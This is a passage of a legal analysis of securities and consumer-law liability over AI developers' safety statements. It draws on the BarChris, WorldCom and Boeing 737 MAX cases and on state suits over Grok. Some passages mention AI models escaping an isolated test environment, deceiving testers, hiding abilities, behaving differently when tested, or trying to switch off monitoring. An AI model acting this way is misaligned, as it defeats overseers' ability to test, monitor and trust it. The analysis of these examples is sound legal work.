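An arbitration clause would do more, because it would send each investor to a private arbitrator and could rule out class actions, as Wilson Sonsini, a law firm named on the cover of Anthropic's filing, noted. An investor who lost $23 on each of 100 shares would have a claim for $2,300, far less than it would cost to prove what an AI laboratory knew about its models. For years the SEC effectively kept companies with such clauses from going public by refusing to speed up the effective date of their registration statements, according to Simpson Thacher (2025). It ended this practice in September 2025 with a policy statement, *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers*.

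Companies incorporated in Delaware, such as Anthropic, face another obstacle to requiring arbitration. A state law in force since August 2025 allows a charter to choose the forum for certain claims only if shareholders can still bring them in at least one Delaware court. The SEC took no position on whether federal arbitration law overrides this rule. Anthropic refiled its charter with the November amendment. Reporters who covered the offering mentioned no arbitration clause, and they would probably have noticed one in the largest IPO in history. But they might well have passed over a federal forum clause because such clauses are so common.

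## WorldCom and BarChris: what banks and directors must check

The due diligence defence protects the 22 banks that sold Anthropic's shares, and the directors who approved the sale, only if they investigated reasonably. Congress defined this as what a prudent person would do "in the management of his own property", but did not say how much checking that takes. Most of the detail comes from two cases in the federal trial court in New York, one about BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, and the other about WorldCom, a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002. Both concerned false financial accounts, so applying them to statements about AI safety takes some guesswork.

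### BarChris: good questions and no checks

BarChris Construction took small down payments from its customers and let them pay the rest over several years. Its sales grew from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $9 million in 1960, but it was always short of cash. In May 1961 it sold debentures (unsecured bonds) to the public, and in October 1962 it filed for bankruptcy.

*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (McLean, 1968) found after a trial that BarChris's prospectus was badly wrong. It reported $6.9 million of unfilled orders when the true figure was $2.4 million, and nearly twice the gross profit BarChris had earned in the latest quarter. It also left out $386,615 of unpaid loans from the company's officers, more than $1.3 million of exposure to customers who had fallen behind on payments, and a plan to spend about $1 million of the proceeds on old debts.

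A partner at Drexel, the lead underwriter, read reports on the bowling industry, asked BarChris's banks about the company and went to three meetings on drafts of the prospectus. Drexel's lawyer insisted that the figure for orders be "hard and fast", not "puffy", and BarChris's treasurer agreed. But nobody looked at the contracts behind the figure. A junior lawyer spent one day at BarChris's office, mostly reading board minutes. When he asked for the minutes of the executive committee, the treasurer said that nobody had written them up, and Drexel's lawyer later accepted that the meetings had been routine. But the treasurer's own notes recorded a long discussion of customers' arrears, and a report that BarChris was building or about to build 12 alleys without a buyer.

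McLean held that underwriters who ask management the right questions must also "make some reasonable attempt to verify" the answers, because officers who want a bank to sell their securities may exaggerate or lie. He expected underwriters to check what was easy to verify, not to conduct an audit. Drexel was bound by its lawyers' failure, as were the seven other underwriters, who had done nothing and relied on Drexel. The same rule would apply to the smaller banks in Anthropic's offering if they left the checking to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

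McLean also held the directors liable. BarChris's founders had little schooling and may not have understood the prospectus, but he ruled that a director who signs is liable whether or not he has read it. Auslander, a bank chairman, had joined the board a month before the offering. He signed a separate signature page, never saw the final document and believed the officers who told him it was correct, but McLean did not excuse him for being new. McLean expected most of Grant, the company's lawyer, who was also a director and had drafted the registration statement. Grant honestly believed it was true, but he had not read the company's main financing agreements. On this reasoning, a director whom an AI developer chose for expertise in AI safety would probably have to check the safety passages more thoroughly than one chosen for expertise in finance.

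### WorldCom: a few telephone calls

WorldCom was the second-largest telecommunications company in the world. Its biggest expense was line costs, mainly what it paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. In April 2001 its managers moved $771 million of these costs out of expenses and into capital accounts. Capital costs are deducted from profit over years rather than all at once, so the first quarter looked much more profitable than it was. Within a month WorldCom sold $11.9 billion of bonds under a registration statement that included the false figures. When the company corrected its accounts, its net worth fell from about $50 billion to about minus $20 billion.

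Evidence reviewed before trial in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004) indicated that the banks had done very little checking. For an earlier sale of $5 billion of bonds in 2000, the only written record was a memorandum by the banks' lawyers, which described one call with WorldCom's finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and a reading of board minutes, public filings and press releases. In 2001 the banks held two calls with Sullivan and a third that the auditor, Arthur Andersen, joined. Sullivan said there was nothing else material to disclose, and the bankers did not pursue the matter further.

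Several of the banks had lowered their internal credit ratings of WorldCom in February 2001, and J.P. Morgan was buying protection against a default. Yet the banks told investors in the roadshow script that WorldCom had "the strongest credit profile" of the largest broadband companies. A bank that sells an AI developer's shares while its lending department cuts its exposure to the developer over safety concerns would have the same kind of evidence in its files.

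The banks argued that no reasonable inquiry could have uncovered a fraud that WorldCom's managers had hidden even from the auditor. Cote rejected this defence. A bank must investigate even if it would have found nothing, since nobody can know what an investigation would have found without doing one. When a manager mentioned an unfamiliar entry called "prepaid capacity", WorldCom's internal auditors traced the transfers within hours. A bank that investigates reasonably and finds nothing is not liable, even if the prospectus is false. So a bank that never asked for an AI developer's test records could not excuse itself by showing that the model had deceived its testers. It would have a defence if it had examined the records properly and been deceived too.

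Cote ruled that the 2001 registration statement was false about line costs, but left it to a jury to decide whether the banks had investigated reasonably. The banks settled before a jury decided, so neither she nor a jury found them liable. Citigroup paid $2.575 billion, JPMorgan $2 billion and Bank of America $460 million, according to The New York Sun's *Judge Approves Return of $6B to WorldCom Investors*. The Sun Journal reported that JPMorgan had turned down a $1.37 billion deal a year earlier, so the delay cost it $630 million. These sums are an imperfect measure of what poor due diligence costs, because Citigroup, for example, was also settling fraud claims over its analyst's recommendations of WorldCom.

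WorldCom's outside directors paid nearly $25 million of their own money. This was unusual, since the company or its insurers normally pay on directors' behalf, and it may worry an individual director more than the billions the banks paid.

### Experts, consent and comfort letters

How much a bank or director must check a statement in a filing depends on whether it rests on an expert's authority. If it does, they need only show that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to doubt it. For any other statement, they must show that they investigated and that the investigation gave them reasonable ground to believe it. In BarChris, Drexel and Auslander therefore escaped liability for the audited 1960 figures but not for the order book or the 1961 results, which no expert had certified.

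The statute names accountants, engineers and appraisers as experts, along with anyone else whose profession gives authority to what they say. Some of the BarChris defendants argued that the lawyers who wrote the prospectus were experts too, which would have made the whole document expert work, but McLean rejected this. Others can rely on an expert's authority only if the filing presents the passage as resting on that authority and the expert agrees in writing. Section 7 of the Securities Act requires the company to file this consent, and the SEC's Rule 436 applies the requirement to expert opinions that the filing quotes or summarises. Experts have good reason to refuse because consent exposes them to liability.

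Safety disclosures normally meet neither condition, because the developer's own managers write them and the experts named in an IPO filing are usually only the financial auditors. If a prospectus merely mentions that an outside group tested a model, the banks still have to investigate the prospectus's statements about the tests.

A developer could in principle ask an evaluator to certify a passage on testing and to consent to being named. Mining companies do something similar when they file the consent of the engineers or geologists who estimated their reserves. But mining has recognised qualifications and rules for estimating reserves, while AI evaluation has no licensing body and few agreed standards, so a court might not accept it as a profession that gives authority to a statement. A small evaluator would also take on far more liability than it could pay. If AI auditing became an established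 profession, courts might accept its authority, but a small evaluator would still be unable to cover the liability.

Banks also ask the company's auditor for a *comfort letter*, a private letter about figures it has not audited. The auditor typically writes that it has carried out limited procedures and that nothing it saw suggests the figures need material changes. In 2000, Andersen gave this assurance that WorldCom's latest quarterly figures followed accepted accounting principles. In 2001, it wrote only that it had no reason to think WorldCom had prepared the figures on a different basis from earlier ones. A J.P. Morgan banker noticed the change. A banker at Salomon Smith Barney, Citigroup's investment bank, thought it was important to understand the change but advised against being "too vocal" because WorldCom was difficult on the subject.

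Cote held that a comfort letter is important evidence of due diligence but cannot establish it alone, and that it does not make unaudited figures count as expert statements. Auditors generally confine these letters to figures from the accounting records. For an AI developer, the letter might cover the cost of computing, but not how many models the developer tested or how often a model refused dangerous requests.

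Banks usually also get a letter from their lawyers stating that nothing has led the lawyers to think the rest of the prospectus is misleading. Drexel's letter did not help it, because the lawyers wrote that they had not verified what BarChris had told them.

### Red flags

A *red flag* is a fact that would make a prudent person doubt a statement. If it concerns an expert's part of the filing, the banks can no longer rely on the expert alone. They must investigate the rest of the filing anyway, and a red flag there shows them where to look more closely.

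The most important red flag in WorldCom was public. The company reported line costs of 43% of its revenue in 1999, a significantly lower share than at its competitors AT&T and Sprint, according to the investors' calculations. The banks replied that anyone could have compared the figures and nobody had alleged fraud. Cote answered that underwriters are supposed to bring expertise that ordinary readers lack, and she left the question to the jury. But she ruled that it was not a red flag that WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had enormous personal debts secured on his shares. The debts gave him a motive to inflate the share price, but nothing suggested that he was dishonest. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's race with its competitors would not by itself give a bank reason to doubt what the developer says about testing.

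Three kinds of public fact about AI models are stronger candidates. One is a disclosed incident, though its weight depends on which claim the bank is checking. When Anthropic found that its agents had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment, a bank had reason to doubt any claim that Anthropic's test environments were secure. The incident gave the bank much less reason to doubt a claim that Anthropic tests every model before release.

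Employees' warnings matter most when they can be checked. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI until May 2024, wrote on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The remark about products is an opinion, but a bank could check the complaint about computing power against OpenAI's records and its earlier promise to give that team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured.

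A critical outside review is probably the strongest of the three, because the reviewers know the subject and may have seen unpublished material. METR's doubts about the methods in Anthropic's risk report should have led the banks to examine any passage in the prospectus that relied on the report.

The banks can answer that the filing itself discloses these problems to investors. This is a good answer to a claim that the prospectus left something out. Anthropic also printed 93 pages of risk factors, whereas WorldCom in 2000 had a draft list of them taken out of its prospectus. But no warning can cure a misstatement of present or past facts, such as a developer's claim to test every model when it doesn't. Disclosing an incident may even weaken the banks' position on related claims, since they cannot then say that they had no reason to look.

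### Checking one sentence

Suppose a developer wants to write in its prospectus, "we evaluate models for dangerous capabilities before release". No court has considered what a bank must do to check such a sentence, but WorldCom and BarChris give a good idea of what would be required.

The bank should start by pinning down what the sentence means. "Models" might or might not include minor updates, or models that only the developer's staff use. "Release" might mean the first paying customer or an earlier preview for selected partners. If the managers give different answers, the bank can have the sentence rewritten. Then it should look at original records, as McLean required:

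| What the bank needs to know | Records to request | What would contradict the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models customers received, and when | Billing and server logs | A model missing from the safety team's list |
| Which models the developer tested | Raw results, with dates and exact model versions | Tests that ran after release, or only on an earlier version |
| Which dangers the tests covered | Test plans and the safety framework in force at the time | No test for a danger that the framework lists |
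| Who approved the release | Approval memos, waivers and written objections | A waiver that let a model out before its tests were finished |

The release dates should come from the billing system because the safety team may not know what it missed. Suppose the logs list 14 releases in two years and the archive has test results for 13. The release without results is a faster version of a tested model, and managers thought it needed no new tests. A court might find the gap immaterial, as McLean thought investors would not have cared that BarChris had overstated its 1960 sales by about 8%. But the sentence is easy to change to "new models and major updates", and a prudent bank would insist on it.

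The bank should interview the head of evaluations, the engineers who ran the tests and whoever approved each release, and should speak to the engineers without their managers present. It should also interview outside evaluators and, if possible, someone who objected to a release or has left the company. Courts give weight to confirmation from outsiders. In *Software Toolworks* (1994), a case about a video-game company, the underwriters had surveyed retailers and confirmed the company's returns policy with its customers. An appeals court cleared them on those points but not on a set of suspicious late sales, for which they had mostly taken the company's word.

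Bankers cannot judge test results, so they would need a specialist with no ties to the developer. Cote suggested that a prudent underwriter might consult accounting experts about unusual accounting, and the same should hold for AI tests. The specialist could check whether the tests could detect the dangers they were meant for, and repeat a few on the version that customers use. It would be much harder to find out whether the model had behaved differently because it recognised the tests, but the sentence contains no promise that it hadn't. The specialist would work for the bank and would not appear in the prospectus, so hiring one would not turn the sentence into an expert's statement.

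Finally, the bank may have to prove all this years later, so it should record who asked what, who answered, which documents it reviewed and how it resolved each doubt. It should also repeat the main questions on the day the registration statement takes effect, because courts judge the statement as of that date. If the developer refuses access, then under Cote's opinion the bank must insist on disclosure, withdraw from the offering or bear the risk.

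This list is demanding, and a bank could probably do less and still succeed. In *Feit v. Leasco* (1971), the underwriters had gone through the registration statement line by line, studied the company's records and questioned its main bank, and the judge thought they had "just barely" done enough.

It is not known how the banks checked Anthropic's safety statements, but they worked under unusual restrictions. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reported that Anthropic told some banks to put no more than four bankers on the deal. Most of the banks had to read documents on a platform that did not let them save copies. One amended filing arrived at about 2 a.m., and the banks had several hours to approve it. The SEC has long refused to accept competitive pressure as an excuse for a poor investigation. The 2 a.m. amendment was mainly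 about the price range, though, and much of the safety text had existed in draft since at least September. The ban on saving copies could be a bigger problem, because a bank that kept no documents may struggle to show what it checked.

### What a bank could owe, and who shares the bill

Section 11 limits the liability of a bank that took 20% of Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering to about $16.3 billion. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each took 20.5% and stood to earn about $113 million in fees, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO to generate $550 million in fees for Wall Street banks*. Each bank's maximum liability is nearly 150 times its fee. The limit does not apply to a bank that knowingly received a benefit from the issuer that similar underwriters did not share in proportion, according to the statute's text on Justia.

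Investors can demand all their damages from any one underwriter, up to its limit, so the limit protects a bank less than it seems to. If Anthropic's shares fell to $60, the shares the 20% bank underwrote would account for only $4.5 billion of the maximum damages of $22.5 billion, but investors could collect $16.3 billion from it. At any price above $66.40, the total damages would be below the bank's limit, and it could have to pay all of them.

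Banks try to pass this risk back to the company. In a typical underwriting agreement, the company promises to reimburse the banks for what they have to pay over a false prospectus, unless they supplied the false information themselves. US courts often refuse to enforce this promise, which is called *indemnity*. In *Globus* (1969), an appeals court denied indemnity to an underwriter that had known of the falsehood, and in *Eichenholtz* (1995) another court denied it to underwriters accused of negligence. The courts reasoned that a bank that could always recover its losses would have little reason to investigate. Indemnity is also worthless if the company has collapsed, as WorldCom had. Investors would probably collect from Anthropic first, so they would most need to collect from the banks if a disaster ruined the company.

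*Contribution* divides the loss among the defendants. A bank that pays more than its share can recover some of the money from the others who are liable, unless it committed fraud and they did not. This rule undid the WorldCom directors' first settlement. In January 2005, ten of them agreed to pay $54 million, a third of it their own money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WorldCom Directors Settle Lawsuit*. When outside directors settle, the law reduces what the remaining defendants owe by the directors' share of the blame, or by what the directors paid if that is more. If a jury had put the damages at $10 billion and blamed the directors for 10%, the banks would have owed $1 billion less, and investors would have received only $54 million in its place. The investors tried to avoid this by tying the reduction to what the directors could afford. Cote did not allow it, and the deal collapsed.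 The directors reached a new settlement after the banks had settled.

Banks face less risk over a prospectus in the UK and in parts of the EU. In the UK, the issuer, its directors and anyone who accepts responsibility for the prospectus or authorises its contents must compensate investors for losses caused by false statements, unless they made proper enquiries and reasonably believed the statements were true. A bank does not normally become responsible merely by underwriting or advising. Since January 2026, investors who sue over certain forecasts must also show that the person responsible knew the forecast was false or was reckless about whether it was true. EU law requires each member state to hold responsible at least one of the issuer or its board, the offeror, the person seeking the listing or a guarantor, and leaves the rest to national law. In Germany, banks that apply for a listing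 alongside the issuer usually share responsibility for the prospectus, but they are liable only if they knew of the error or were grossly negligent. Dutch courts have been stricter. In 2009 the Netherlands' Supreme Court held the internet company World Online and its lead banks responsible for misleading investors in the company's share offering.

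## Boeing's 737 MAX and SpaceX's Grok: safety statements outside a prospectus

Most developers' safety disclosures appear in press releases, system cards, interviews and terms of service rather than in a prospectus. Section 11 does not apply to these statements, so investors usually have to prove fraud under Rule 10b-5. The litigation over Boeing's 737 MAX is probably the best guide to how such claims fare, because it also concerns a complicated product whose maker did much of the safety testing itself. The new state lawsuits over SpaceX's chatbot Grok rely on consumer law instead.

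### What Boeing said and what it knew

Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an older design. The engines tended to push the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the plane's angle, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times in ten minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

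In November Boeing's internal Safety Review Board concluded that repeated activation of MCAS was an "airplane safety issue" that Boeing had to fix. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, learned of this in mid-November, according to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022). Boeing's shares had fallen more than 11% by 20 November, and he complained in an email that the company was spending too much time on defence. Some drafts of a press release mentioned a planned software update, and Muilenburg suggested removing the reference. The release Boeing issued on 27 November did not mention MCAS. It highlighted facts that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, and assured passengers that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's shares then rose 4.8%.

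On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people, and regulators worldwide grounded the MAX. By then, Boeing's review of the plane's safety certification had found gaps in the paperwork, and Boeing's lawyers had found a 2016 chat in which Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Forkner had just discovered that MCAS worked at much lower speeds than he had told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Muilenburg knew about the chat, but in April he told analysts that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification. When *The New York Times* reported Forkner's messages on 18 October 2019, Boeing's shares fell 6.8%, or about $25 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* (2026).

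### Carelessness for the SEC, fraud for shareholders

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Muilenburg $1 million, to settle SEC charges over the November and April statements. Neither party admitted or denied the findings. The SEC (2022) announced that the money would go into a fund for harmed investors.

The SEC accused Boeing and its former chief executive of negligence, not of intending to deceive anyone. It used two parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers false statements in the offer or sale of securities. The section applied because Boeing sold bonds several times in 2019 without correcting its earlier statements. It also covers private sales, so it could apply to an AI developer that used a careless system card to sell bonds to a few institutions. But most US courts allow only the government to enforce it.

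Shareholders had to show scienter. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), the federal trial court in Chicago agreed that Muilenburg had misled investors by saying after the first crash that pilots could rely on an existing procedure. But it dismissed the claim because the shareholders had focused on what "Boeing knew" and alleged too little about what Muilenburg knew when he spoke. The safety board's findings suggested negligence on his part at worst. The shareholders added detail to their allegations, and in 2024 Judge Franklin Valderrama let the case continue. He also took into account the knowledge of the people who had prepared and approved Boeing's statements.

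This matters for AI developers because the people who understand a test result often work several levels below the chief executive. Suppose an evaluation team finds that a model hides some of its abilities, and the team's manager tells nobody. The company then publishes a system card saying that the model doesn't hide abilities. If the manager helped write or approve the card, shareholders can argue that the company committed fraud. If the manager had no part in it and the people who wrote it believed it was true, the claim probably fails, though the SEC might still show negligence if the developer was selling securities.

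In a separate case, shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety. The claim did not depend on anything Boeing had told investors, and the directors settled it for $237.5 million.

### Which safety statements count

Courts have readily classified some of Boeing's statements, treating "Safety is a core value for us" as puffery and the statement that pilots could deal with MCAS by following existing procedures as a factual claim. According to the shareholders, Boeing's safety board had already found that those procedures would reset MCAS without switching it off.

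Judges disagree about whether the plain statement "the airplane is safe" can mislead. The court's 2022 opinion called it puffery. Two years later Valderrama held that it could mislead, as reported in A&O Shearman's *Illinois District Court Narrows Claims In Putative Class Action Against Airplane Manufacturer* (2024). Judge Manish Shah of the same court disagreed with Valderrama in a separate suit by a group of funds, *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026). He also dismissed the claim over "as safe as any airplane", which the SEC had considered material.

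They disagree about how investors read a reassurance after an accident. Shah thought investors expect executives to sound optimistic after a tragedy, and discount it. Valderrama thought they would assume Boeing had investigated before it spoke, so the crash made the reassurance more informative. Valderrama's view fits better with *Omnicare*, where the Supreme Court asked what basis a reasonable investor would expect an opinion to have. The 4.8% rise on the day of the press release also gives it some support, although investors may have been reacting to the suggestion that the pilots were to blame.

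An AI developer's claim at a launch event that its model is "safe" is therefore probably puffery. The developer takes on more legal risk by using the word after an incident, or in a system card, where readers expect it to summarise test results.

Shah's rulings on Boeing's later conduct are the most relevant to developers' claims about their safety frameworks. After the crashes, Boeing announced new reporting channels and safety programmes. The funds alleged that these existed mostly on paper, and that this became clear when a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. Shah agreed that investors would care whether the programmes were real, and that announcing programmes that existed "in name only" would mislead them. Boeing had also praised the plane's recertification as methodical and rigorous, although its staff had allegedly coached test pilots in the simulator, according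 to Mondaq's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026). The funds lost on both points because they could not show that the executives knew. Their challenge to Boeing's claims that it was prioritising safety also failed, because Shah treated those claims as puffery or as forecasts, which the safe harbour protects for a listed company. None of the 251 statements that the funds had added over the Alaska Airlines accident survived.

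### Vague statements and the share price

Even if a vague statement counts as material, shareholders who want to sue as a class must still link it to the share price. Vague statements rarely cause a visible rise, so shareholders argue that the statement kept the price from falling. For example, a developer whose shares trade at $100 says "safety is at the heart of our work," and the price does not move. A year later, a newspaper reports that the company has closed its safety team, and the shares fall to $90. The shareholders infer from the fall that the statement had kept the price $10 too high.

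The Supreme Court considered this argument in *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Goldman had told investors that its clients' interests always came first and that it had extensive procedures for managing conflicts of interest. Its shares fell in 2010 when the SEC sued it for fraud over a mortgage investment that a hedge fund had helped to design and was betting against. The Court said that a fall in price is weaker evidence that an earlier statement had kept the price up when the statement is general and the later news is specific. Investors might have paid the same for Goldman's shares before the lawsuit even if it had never made its general statements. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class.

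The closed safety team raises the same difficulty. Part of the $10 fall might come from fear of accidents or the expectation that more researchers will leave, and the old slogan may not have affected the price. If the developer had written "our safety team has 200 members", the newspaper report would have contradicted it, and the shareholders could ask what investors would have paid had they known the true number.

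A judge can thus rule vague language immaterial at the start of a case, and the company can cite the vagueness again to oppose a class action. Losing the class often ends the suit. Investors do better with claims based on specific statements. In March 2026 Valderrama certified a class of people who had bought Boeing shares between November 2018 and the day of the Forkner report. He refused to extend the period to December 2019, partly because the market had already learned that the plane would not return to service that year.

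Stempel (2026), in *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, reported that an appeals court decertified another class of Boeing shareholders in July after finding that they had no suitable method of calculating damages for the whole class. The shareholders had accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before a door panel blew out on a MAX 9.

### Silence and half-truths

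A developer that finds a dangerous flaw does not commit fraud merely by keeping quiet. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would sharply cut the use of such oil in ships. Macquarie did not discuss the rule with investors. In 2018 it announced a drop in storage business, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court unanimously held that failing to make a required disclosure does not by itself support a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers statements. Investors must identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. The Court did not decide whether silence can form part of a wider fraudulent scheme.

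Boeing's press release was a half-truth. Rule 10b-5 did not require Boeing to publish its safety board's finding as soon as the board reached it. But Boeing chose to discuss the causes of the crash and the safety of the plane, and it left out the finding that most undercut its account.

Suppose an AI model tries to switch off its monitoring in 2% of test trials. If the developer publishes nothing about the test, shareholders have no claim under *Macquarie*. If it writes that the model "followed instructions in 98% of trials", the figure is correct, but readers will probably take the other 2% for ordinary mistakes. This half-truth can be fraud if the author understood that effect. For a prospectus, Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require.

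Developers with something to hide therefore have a reason to say less. State safety laws such as SB 53 limit that option.

### The states' lawsuits over Grok

SpaceX bought Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia became the first states to sue over Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok* (2026). They allege that Grok made sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent, while the companies told users that they did not allow such images. Both states rely on the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. From a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images, the group estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

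The states call several safety statements false, including the promise of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reported that Oregon also cites xAI's policies against such exploitation and a 14 January announcement by X's Safety account. In that announcement, X, the social network that hosts Grok, said it had introduced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. Oregon points to later tests in which Grok could still make sexualised images in some circumstances.

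The "zero tolerance" statement is harder to challenge. SpaceX can answer that it described how the company treats offenders and did not guarantee that the software would block every attempt. Virginia has grounds to dispute the statement even on that reading, since it alleges that more than 90% of the reports xAI sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children in late 2025 were at first useless to the police. The January announcement is easier to test because it describes what a product does. But X was describing the @Grok account on X, so a test on the separate Grok app would not prove the announcement false.

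SpaceX called such images abhorrent and blamed users who had broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards. It said that it had promptly tightened those safeguards earlier in the year, and that its classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated" and check every output afterwards. This answer is a safety disclosure by a company whose shares now trade publicly. The word "every" makes it easy to check, because SpaceX's server logs would show whether any prompts had bypassed the screening. Virginia's investigators said that shortly before the filing Grok still turned ordinary photos of real people into sexualised ones, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). That does not prove SpaceX's answer false, since a classifier can screen every prompt and still let harmful ones through.

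Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and says that about 6.4 million X accounts were located in the state. If a court counted every account as a violation, the total could reach $16 billion, though courts seldom impose anything close to the theoretical maximum. Even $16 billion would be less than 1% of the roughly $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX planned to list.

No shareholder appears to have sued over Grok's safety as of early December 2026. One likely reason is that SpaceX listed in June, months after the images had made headlines, so its public shareholders bought when the scandal was already public. To have a claim, they would need a later false statement, or one in SpaceX's prospectus, and a fall in the share price when the truth came out.

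### What a whistleblower can prove

Shareholders often depend on insiders to show what executives knew. On 9 June 2026, three days before the planned listing, the former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. According to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says he complained repeatedly about weak safeguards. He says Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately comment, and no court is known to have ruled on his claims.

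Kim's most useful allegation for investors is that Ba tried to misdescribe Grok Code 1, a coding model, to avoid tests that EU law required, and that Elon Musk had to intervene, as reported in Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*. If true, this would suggest that Musk knew of at least one attempt to avoid testing. But Kim also says that Musk had told xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. SpaceX could use that part of the complaint to argue that Musk honestly believed what he later said about safety.

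The Boeing cases show how closely such evidence has to fit the statement being challenged. Edward Pierson warned Muilenburg directly about poor quality control at a Boeing factory, but the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* gave the warning no weight for the statements of November 2018 because it came in December. The court also thought it too weak to show that Muilenburg knew his production target could not be met. Kim left xAI before the image scandal began, so his complaints could show little about what executives knew of it. The complaints bear more directly on any claims SpaceX made about testing for weapons risks. Because Kim sued before the listing, SpaceX can argue that buyers already knew of his allegations.

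### One sentence under several laws

A false safety statement can breach several laws at once, two of which are specific to AI. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It also prohibits large developers from misstating their compliance with their own safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53.

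| Law | Who may sue | State of mind | What the developer may pay | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Attorney general, district attorneys, consumers who lost money | For penalties, the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law | Up to $25,000 per violation, or consumers' losses | Since 1971 |
| Virginia's Consumer Protection Act | Attorney general, local prosecutors, consumers who suffered a loss | None for an injunction, wilfulness for penalties | Up to $2,500 per wilful violation, or consumers' losses | Since 1977 |
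| California's SB 53 | Attorney general only | No intent needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general only | Probably as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC | Negligence | Penalties | Since 1933 |
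| Rule 10b-5 | Buyers and sellers of the securities, SEC | Scienter | Investors' losses, or penalties | Since 1942 |

In August 2025, xAI wrote in its *Risk Management Framework* that its criterion for deploying a model was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. A hypothetical case based on this rule shows how the laws differ. Suppose another large developer, with listed shares, adopts the same rule, then releases a model that answered 3 in 20 in the developer's own tests and leaves the rule on its website.

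California's attorney general would have the simplest case. The rule concerns catastrophic risk, and the developer's own results contradict it. SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its framework, so the release would be a violation even if the company had never claimed to comply. The developer could defend the statement by showing that it reasonably believed a faulty test that had reported 1 in 50. But the penalty is small for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York could bring a similar case over a release after 1 January 2027.

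Consumer law fits the sentence less well, because few people choose a chatbot by how often it refuses questions about weapons, and the danger falls mostly on people who never used it. The states would have a stronger case if the developer had repeated the figure in its advertising. Consumer law fits the claims about Grok better, since "zero tolerance" was addressed to users. SB 53 fits them less well, because sexual images, however harmful, do not normally fall within its definition of catastrophic risk.

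The number helps shareholders under Rule 10b-5 because a court could hardly dismiss "fewer than 1 in 20" as puffery. People who bought after the release have the stronger claim, since by then the rule misdescribed what the company did. When earlier buyers bought, the rule was only a promise, which is harder to prove false. Both groups must show that someone responsible for the statement knew about the 3 in 20 figure or recklessly ignored it, and that the shares fell when the truth came out. If the developer sold bonds in the meantime, the SEC could act on negligence alone.

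### Whether required reports encourage candour

Investors cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they can use the documents these laws require. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a similar case involving Cruise, General Motors' self-driving-car business. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told the public that the car had stopped on impact, while federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. In 2025 a federal court in Michigan compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough to support allegations of both falsity and scienter.

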